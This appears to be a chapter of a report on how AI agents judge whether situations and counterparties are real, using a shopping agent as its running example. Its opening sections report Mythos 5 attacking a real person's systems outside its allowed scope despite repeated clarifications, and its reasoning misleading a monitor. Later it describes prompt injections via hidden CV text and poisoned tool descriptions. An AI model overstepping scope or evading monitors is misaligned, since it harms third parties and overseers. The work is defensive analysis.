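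Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed that run with simulated tools and reported the results in AISI's full technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a harness periodically replaces the conversation with a summary. The team took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the team also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still continued in three of 25.

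When asked with about four clarifications, the model usually answered correctly that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in situations where they gave that answer. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't attack, but it may have suspected a test.

The clarifications were true of the original incident, but the maintainer in these replays was simulated, so a model would have been right to disbelieve them. Disbelief probably doesn't explain Mythos 5's behaviour, since it said when asked that a real person would be harmed. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this analysis because it was too aware of the simulation. In 89% of runs in a separate set of simulated exercises, it stated that its tools' results were fabricated.

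The position of the text may help explain why one sentence stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's experiment while 16 clarifications failed in AISI's. When Anthropic reminded the model which systems were in scope, it stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three steps earlier. AISI's clarifications were part of a summary, and the model could then work for up to 50 turns.

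Mythos 5's claims in its reasoning that nothing was real also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which uses another Claude model to look for dangerous behaviour. The system flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, compared with about 50% when Anthropic hid it.

### Why a model can't test whoever runs it

Dana's harness had a trusted key, a source of random numbers and a computer that the other side didn't control, so it could challenge the sales agent. A model has none of these. Whoever runs it supplies all its input, including the results of its tools, the date and any random numbers. They can also stop it, restore an earlier state and try again with different input, and the model will have no record of the previous attempt.

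In Anthropic's experiments, this control extended to the model's own reasoning. The researchers inserted a sentence into the internal research model's reasoning as if the model had thought of it. The model backed off in every replay when the sentence said that the situation was real, and in none when it said that the internet was simulated. The researchers also told Mythos 5 that its answer to a question was a private note, although they could read it. Mythos 5 then acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time, instead of 13%.

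A password hidden in the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) wouldn't solve the problem, because someone with a copy of the weights could run as many copies of the model as they liked and try passwords until one worked. A public key in the weights is safer because it doesn't need to be secret, but a thief who can alter the weights might replace it.

The underlying limit is simple. A model's reply depends only on its weights, its input and the random numbers used to choose its words. If a simulator gives it exactly the input it would have received in the real world, then:

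P(reply | input, real) = P(reply | input, simulated)

No question the model asks itself can separate the two cases, however intelligent it is.

Most simulations are imperfect, so a model can sometimes find clues. In a test that AISI described in April 2026, an agent running in a sandbox worked out the institute's name and who was operating it. But clues can also make a simulation seem real or a real setting seem simulated. In one of Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated exercises, Mythos 5 saw a genuine-looking certificate for GitHub and concluded that it had to be talking to the real site, because no simulator could have GitHub's private key. That reasoning would have been sound for a real certificate check, but another language model was writing the results of Mythos 5's commands, including the result of the check.

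*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that none of the models it tested could reliably tell AISI's simulated runs from real use. Models also suspect simulations during real work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that this happened in 0.76% of its internal traffic. If Dana's agent decided that Northgate was a mock shop, it might order ten televisions as a test.

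### Signed messages and outside witnesses

Suppose Anthropic signed a statement that a certain machine belonged to a real company. If an honest company ran the agent, its harness could check the signature, which would stop strangers from posing as the developer. The signature wouldn't protect the model from a dishonest operator, who has several ways round it:

- The operator can leave the message out.
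- The operator can skip the check and tell the model that a false message passed, since the model can't reliably do the arithmetic itself.
- The operator can replay an old message. A random challenge normally prevents this, but if the operator restores the model to the same state with the same random numbers, it will issue the same challenge, and the recorded answer will fit.

Evidence from an outside service has similar limits. Some public services publish a fresh, signed random number every minute. A message that contains one of these numbers can't have been written before the number came out. But an operator could show the model that message years later, and the model, which has no independent clock, couldn't tell how much time had passed.

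Attestation could help more, because sealed hardware can keep the harness, the random numbers and the checks out of the operator's reach. But someone who steals the weights can run a copy on ordinary hardware and show it the same text, including a report that the hardware is sealed, and the copy can't detect this. Outsiders are better able to check. A bank, for example, can require fresh evidence from the hardware before accepting an order.

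The people who set up a test can apply the same principle by putting the check outside the model. They could sign a list of the machines in the exercise, and the network could block connections to anything else. It would then matter much less whether the model can tell what is real. Anthropic thinks its incidents wouldn't have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.

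### What developers tell models about impostors

Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, tells Claude to assume by default that it isn't talking to Anthropic and to be suspicious of unverified claims that it is. If a user's message contains text supposedly from Anthropic, Claude should normally trust that text no more than the user's own words. Claude can be less wary if the text is a request to be more careful.

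This exception makes sense because an impostor usually gains little from making a model more cautious, but it isn't completely safe. The researcher who posed as Ash's owner on Discord got Ash to send false accusations by presenting them as a warning about someone's safety.

OpenAI's Model Spec gives an example in which a user writes that OpenAI's policy has changed and then asks how to build a bomb. The model should refuse, because a user message has only a user's authority, even if it is presented as coming from OpenAI. When the model runs on OpenAI's own servers, the company can give its real instructions a role with more authority.

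In the version of the constitution published in January 2026, Anthropic also asks Claude to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal, and to consider what would be at stake if it were real. Anthropic had written the right rule before it released Mythos 5 in June, but the model still broke it.

### A phrase reserved for the truth

Rules against impostors create a problem for developers, because a model that distrusts every message claiming to come from its developer will also distrust the real ones. Developers make this worse when they test models with invented scenarios. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic acknowledges that it has to weigh honesty towards Claude against such testing, and says it hopes to "help Claude trust us when it counts".

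In *Being honest with AIs* (2025), Lukas Finnveden proposed that a developer could reserve a phrase and promise never to use it with a false statement. Finnveden's main concern was with offers to models whose goals may differ from their developer's, such as a reward for revealing those goals. The offer is pointless if the model takes it for another test. A working version would need roughly these steps:

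1. The developer chooses the phrase and publishes the promise.
2. It trains its models on the promise and on evidence that it has kept it.
3. Its servers remove the phrase from everything that users, websites and tools send to the model.
4. A few authorised staff can add the phrase to a message after someone has checked that the message is true.

The phrase doesn't have to be secret if step 3 works. It could even be a special token that ordinary text can't produce, like the ones that mark roles.

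Someone running stolen weights can defeat this arrangement by skipping step 3 and typing the phrase. A developer could limit the damage by never using the phrase to ask for anything dangerous and by training its models to ignore the phrase in such requests. The phrase can also get past the filter if its spelling is slightly altered, or an employee may misuse it. A single false use could do lasting damage, since later models' training data may include accounts of it.

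In testing, a developer often wants to know what a model would do if it believed a dangerous situation was real, but using the phrase to convince the model of this would break the promise. The developer could still test whether the model believes the phrase by attaching it to true statements.

Models may also learn something from the phrase's absence. Suppose that 10% of alarming situations are real, and that the developer uses the phrase in half of those and never in tests. When the phrase is missing, the chance that the situation is real falls to 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5%. A model that behaves worse when it suspects a test would then be more dangerous in the real cases without the phrase. If the developer used the phrase in only 1% of real cases, the chance would fall only to 9.9%, so rare use does the least harm.

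Neither a signature nor a reserved phrase would have prevented Anthropic's incidents. The people running the exercise told the models they had no internet access and believed it themselves, so they could have signed the statement and added the phrase in good faith, even though it was false. A list of the systems the models were allowed to attack would have been more useful, because it would have stayed correct even after the network failed to contain them.

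## What should an agent do when it cannot verify an identity?

Suppose Dana's agent finds the television for $500 at bluebarn.example, an unfamiliar shop whose valid certificate shows only that it controls its web address. The agent should estimate how likely fraud is, how much Dana could lose and what it would take to find out more. If it refused to deal with any shop it couldn't identify, it would reject many honest ones.

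### What a piece of evidence is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence points towards fraud:

LR = P(evidence | scam) / P(evidence | honest)

A ratio of 1 tells the agent nothing. To update its estimate, the agent multiplies the odds of fraud by the ratio.

Suppose that 2% of shops are fraudulent, so the odds of fraud are 2 to 98, or 0.0204. Suppose also that 95% of scam sites and 99% of honest ones have a valid certificate. Finding a valid certificate then multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.99 = 0.96, which lowers them to 0.0196 and the risk to 1.9%. The harness then looks for the shop's domain in a record of known merchants, where it would find 98% of honest sites and 0.1% of scam sites.

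| Evidence | Share of scam sites | Share of honest sites | Likelihood ratio | Risk of fraud afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid certificate | 95% | 99% | 0.96 | 1.9% |
| Valid certificate and a match in the record | 0.1% match | 98% match | 0.001 for the match | 0.002% |
| Valid certificate but no match | 99.9% don't match | 2% don't match | 50 for the missing match | 49% |

These figures are illustrative, but they show why a certificate is weak evidence of honesty. A swindler can get one in minutes, while it is hard to get into a well-kept merchant record. A strong check also makes the starting guess less important. If the agent had followed a dubious advertisement and 20% of such shops were fraudulent, a match would still cut the risk to about 0.02%.

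As with provenance records, a missing match is weak evidence against a shop if many honest shops aren't listed. If the merchant record covered just 60% of honest shops, finding no match would raise the risk from 1.9% to 4.7%, not to 49%.

The agent can multiply the ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent of one another, both among honest shops and among fraudulent ones. For example, twenty glowing reviews by the same swindler count as one piece of evidence.

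### Is another check worth its cost?

With a 1.9% risk of losing $500, the expected loss is about $9.60. After a match in the record, it is one cent.

Suppose Dana could buy the same television from a shop she knows for $15 more. Without the lookup, the agent's cheapest option is to buy from bluebarn.example and accept an expected loss of $9.60. With the lookup, it buys there if it finds a match and pays the extra $15 at the familiar shop if it doesn't. It has a 3.9% chance of finding no match, so the higher price adds 58 cents on average, and the remaining risk of fraud adds a cent. The lookup is therefore worth up to about $9, far more than a database query costs. For a $5 cable, the expected loss is only ten cents, which might justify an automatic query but not two minutes of Dana's time.

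*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) sets out a similar choice for agents that rely on stored memories: proceed, abstain or pay for more information. The agent may proceed only if the expected loss is low and the probability of serious harm is below a fixed limit. The second condition matters because a low expected loss can still include a small chance of disaster. A 0.01% chance of losing $50,000 has an expected loss of only $5, but Dana might never recover from losing the $50,000.

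### More proof for riskier actions

Voice assistants face a version of this problem, because a guest or a television can give them commands. Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, derive a rule for when such an assistant should act without asking. Let p be the probability that the action is right, G the benefit if it is, C the cost if it isn't, and κ the cost of asking the user. On average, acting is worth pG − (1 − p)C. Asking is worth G − κ, if the answer settles the matter. Acting is at least as good as asking when:

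p ≥ 1 − κ / (G + C)

Suppose the right purchase is worth $50 to Dana and a question costs her $2 in time and irritation.

| Action | Cost if the shop is fraudulent | Required probability that it is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $500 by card, with a refund likely | $25 of trouble | 97.3% |
| Pay $500 by irreversible bank transfer | $500 | 99.6% |
| Send an irreversible $20,000 deposit | $20,000 | 99.99% |

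With only the certificate, the agent is 98.1% sure that bluebarn.example is honest. That is enough for the card payment but not for the transfer. With a match in the record, it is 99.998% sure, which would be enough for all three. The agent needs more proof when the possible harm is greater or harder to undo.

In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue that the threshold should depend mainly on reversibility, because that determines whether a mistake can be remedied. The size of the loss surely matters too, since a payment of 50 cents needs little proof even if it is irreversible.

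They also point out that any such threshold is hard to set. A system can check afterwards whether a payment stayed within budget, but it can't observe what the user really wanted, so it has no reliable way to tune its estimates of intent. Fraud is easier to measure because the user can tell whether the television arrived. A company that runs many agents could use refund claims to check whether the shops it rated 98% safe really were.

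An agent can't give itself permission to act, however confident it is. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) compares the expected value of acting with that of asking, but it rules out any outside action when authorisation is unknown. The agent may still ask for authorisation. Even if Dana's agent were certain that bluebarn.example was honest, it couldn't spend $900 there without authorisation.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proposes a standard that doesn't need exact probabilities. Before the user loses the chance to object, the agent must deal with every assumption behind its action in one of these ways:

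- It confirms the assumption by looking.
- It asks the user, who decides.
- It tells the user about the assumption while the action can still be undone.

If bluebarn.example allows free cancellation, the agent could place the order and immediately tell Dana that it hasn't confirmed who runs the shop. If the payment were a bank transfer, the agent would have to check who runs the shop or ask Dana before ordering.

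### Using a separate channel

Suppose an email in Northgate's name tells the agent that the shop has a new bank account. Replying to the email or calling the number in it would prove nothing, because an impostor could have supplied both. The agent needs an out-of-band check, which uses a channel that it knows about from somewhere else:

1. The harness blocks payments to the new account.
2. It finds a phone number or address for Northgate that it saved before the email arrived.
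3. The agent asks Northgate which account it uses, without mentioning the new number, so that a busy employee can't just say yes.
4. The harness compares the answer with the email and releases the payment only if they match.

If the agent places the call to Northgate itself, an impostor who can imitate an employee's voice would also have to take over Northgate's phone line. This check fails if the attacker already controls the channel, a risk that the agents Doug and Mira overlooked on Discord.

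Dana's agent has no earlier contact details for bluebarn.example. It could look up the company named on the site in an official register, contact the company using the details listed there and ask whether the site belongs to it. This would expose a fraudster who had used a real company's name, but not one who had registered a company to commit fraud.

### Limits that work without an identity

The agent can also make the purchase safer without learning more about the shop. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital for leaders of public services and established businesses, recommends this approach to organisations that agents visit. Loosemore advises them to check who runs an agent and what its user permitted, if the agent carries that evidence. Before any important action, they should also put safeguards in place: a spending cap, a fresh confirmation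 from the person, a receipt and a way to undo the result.

The limits are necessary because many agents, such as those using their owner's logged-in browser, will carry no evidence. The briefing therefore treats a logged-in session as evidence that someone controls the account, not that a human pressed the button. Its flow chart is less consistent because it starts with the rule "No signature, no entry", which the shop couldn't apply to an agent it had mistaken for Dana. Loosemore sees early payment schemes as a sign that the approach can work, but doesn't know whether it will suit benefits, health or housing.

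Dana's agent can use similar limits when it deals with an unknown shop.

A spending cap lowers C in the formula, so the agent needs less proof. The cap should cover the whole task, not just each payment, because the impostors in the *SEA* tests often began with a trivial fee and built up to thousands, and because one swindler may run several shops.

An agent that cannot verify a seller can pay through escrow, in which a neutral company holds the money until the goods arrive. The harness should choose that company from its own list, since a fraudulent seller may recommend a fake one. Paying by card is simpler if the bank will refund the buyer for goods that never arrive. A detailed payment record is no substitute for a refund. Luitel (2026) points out in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* that the record doesn't help when an agent buys something its user didn't approve.

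Refunds also cost honest shops money, because some buyers falsely claim that nothing arrived. Bhatia and Neuman suspect that cheap reversals could also make developers careless, since an agent could guess more often if someone else paid for its mistakes. They propose counting every reversal against the agent that caused it, though nobody has measured whether cheap reversals have this effect.

**Least disclosure.** The agent should give the shop only what the current step requires. It can ask about price and stock without sharing personal details, and give an address only when it places the order. This matters because Dana can get a refund, but she can't take back her date of birth once a stranger has it. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reports a warning from a coalition of global banks that shopping agents could expose card details. A card number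 that works at only one merchant would limit the damage.

### Asking the principal

An agent that is unsure can ask Dana, but people are poor at noticing when an agent has misled them. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people do realistic tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, hidden text in a CV changed the agent's ranking of job candidates. In another, a poisoned tool description made the agent inflate the price of a competitor's travel option. Each participant did three of the nine tasks and later answered a neutral question about whether anything had seemed unusual.

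With a general notice at the start, participants noticed something wrong 8.6% of the time. The rate was 20% with a reminder beside every response and 25% with an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious. Only 2.7% correctly identified the attack. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the differences between the warnings are uncertain, but even with the most effective warning, participants usually didn't notice anything wrong.

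The alerts helped most when checking was easy. In a web search task, the share of participants who noticed something rose from 9.8% with the notice to 50% with the alert. In the travel task, where checking took more work, it rose only from 7.9% to 15%. Participants who missed the attack often trusted the agent more after seeing the warnings, which they took as a sign of a well-made system.

These people were judging an agent's work, not approving a payment to a stranger, so the rates may not carry over to Dana. But they undermine the formula's assumption that Dana will always spot a fraud when asked. If she spots it with probability s, a question saves her (1 − p) × s × C on average. For the $500 transfer, that is $9.60 if she always spots it, $2.40 if she spots it 25% of the time, and 83 cents at 8.6%, which is less than the $2 the question costs her.

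The question should therefore give Dana facts to check, which "Continue with purchase?" does not. A more useful question might be: "Send $500 to Blue Barn Ltd? You have never paid this account, the shop isn't in our merchant record, and the bank can't reverse the transfer." The harness should fill in these facts from its own records, because a model hijacked by a shop could include the swindler's explanation in any question it wrote.

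People stop reading an agent's questions if it asks too many. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), one participant said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself". The team used a mathematical model to choose a few points at which users should check an agent's work. In a test with 48 people, this reduced the time to finish and repair tasks by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. The model minimises time lost to ordinary mistakes and does not account for money lost to fraud. For a payment, the most useful time to ask is just before the agent does something irreversible.

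### Should the model or the harness decide?

The model could do these calculations itself, but it may not act on the answer. Wu and colleagues found that agents often named a risk and paid anyway. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests more broadly whether agents know when not to act, using 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in one detail, such as a missing instruction or two conflicting records, so that the agent should go ahead in one and stop or ask in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

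The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models scored below 50%. Some agents cancelled a flight, found there was no suitable replacement and only then said they couldn't complete the request. Newer models may do better, but Liu and colleagues found that models that were better at completing tasks weren't reliably better at stopping.

Results for voice assistants also support using a separate check. Latif and colleagues cite a preliminary benchmark in which a model chose the right tool in 96–97% of ordinary cases, but stayed silent in only 1% of cases where the same command came from a different speaker. In their own tests on recorded speech, a decision layer outside the model reduced the share of overheard commands that the assistant carried out from 41% to 7–10%. With this layer, the assistant still fulfilled 83–85% of valid requests, assuming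 users answered its questions successfully. The layer also did better than methods that relied on prompting.

A swindler also can't talk a harness out of a rule, as CaMeL's payment policy showed.

The main argument against leaving everything to the harness is that fixed rules miss whatever their author didn't foresee. A rule can check that a payment is below $800 and goes to an approved account, but it won't flag the description "television box, empty".

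A sensible design lets the model add caution but never remove it. In *AIRGuard* (2026), fixed rules determine what the agent has authority to do. A separate risk estimate can then make the harness ask the user, inspect a file, run a program in isolation or block the action, but it can't approve anything outside the agent's authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* likewise says that risk scores may trigger extra approval but must not replace firm prohibitions.

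A component other than the agent can supply the extra judgement. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) describes Veer, which examines a web agent's proposed action when it would commit the user to something. Veer compares the action with the original task and with evidence from the web pages, and checks whether this click would cause the harm or only a later one would. Such a checker could detect the empty box, but if it relies on a language model, a page might mislead that model too.

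Letting the model only add caution also has a weakness, because a dishonest competitor could fill bluebarn.example's reviews with accusations of fraud and drive agents away from an honest shop. The harness can limit this by doing a lookup when the model is suspicious, and refusing only if the lookup finds nothing reassuring.

### Who pays when the agent refuses?

A refusal can cost the user money. Bhatia and Neuman describe an agent that pays a deposit to reserve a flat. When the letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric ID, a security monitor stops the process. This protects the user's data, but the user loses the deposit and the flat without getting to decide whether to share the data. A person could have negotiated. The monitor should instead withhold the data and tell the user what the agent has finished, what it can still undo and what the user will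 lose by stopping. Better still, before paying the deposit, the agent could ask which documents the agency requires.

Delay can do similar damage. If Dana is asleep, the television may sell out before she answers. The agent could reserve it without paying, or follow an instruction she gave in advance, such as "use a card if you can't reach me, but never a transfer". The agent shouldn't accept weaker proof because of a deadline, since a swindler can invent one.

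Many of the legitimate businesses that strict checks wrongly reject are small shops. *ReDence* (2026), a system for detecting scam sites, wrongly flagged 47 legitimate sites in its evaluation. Fourteen were new online shops with recently registered domains and few reviews, and ten were regional financial services in India, Germany, Brazil and South Africa that gave too little information about the organisation behind them. The system also missed 31 malicious sites, including nine job scams that showed signs of fraud only after moving applicants to WhatsApp or Telegram.

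Refusing every unlisted shop could exclude far more honest businesses than fraudulent ones. If 2% of shops are fraudulent and the merchant record covers 60% of honest ones, then out of 1,000 shops the agent would refuse 392 honest ones to avoid about 20 fraudulent ones.

Agents also face such refusals. On 30 September 2026, *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) tested whether two profiles that openly identified themselves as agents could read the home pages of 555 sites. Neither could read the page at 18.9% of the sites, or at 29.2% of the retail sites. If sites turn agents away for identifying themselves, the agents' makers have a reason to disguise them as ordinary browsers, which would leave shops with less evidence of identity than before.

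Some people also have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a person selling a used television who doesn't want to publish a home address. The agent can safely read the seller's listing and ask questions, because nothing is at stake yet. When it is time to pay, escrow can protect Dana without revealing the seller's name to her, although the escrow company will probably want to know it.
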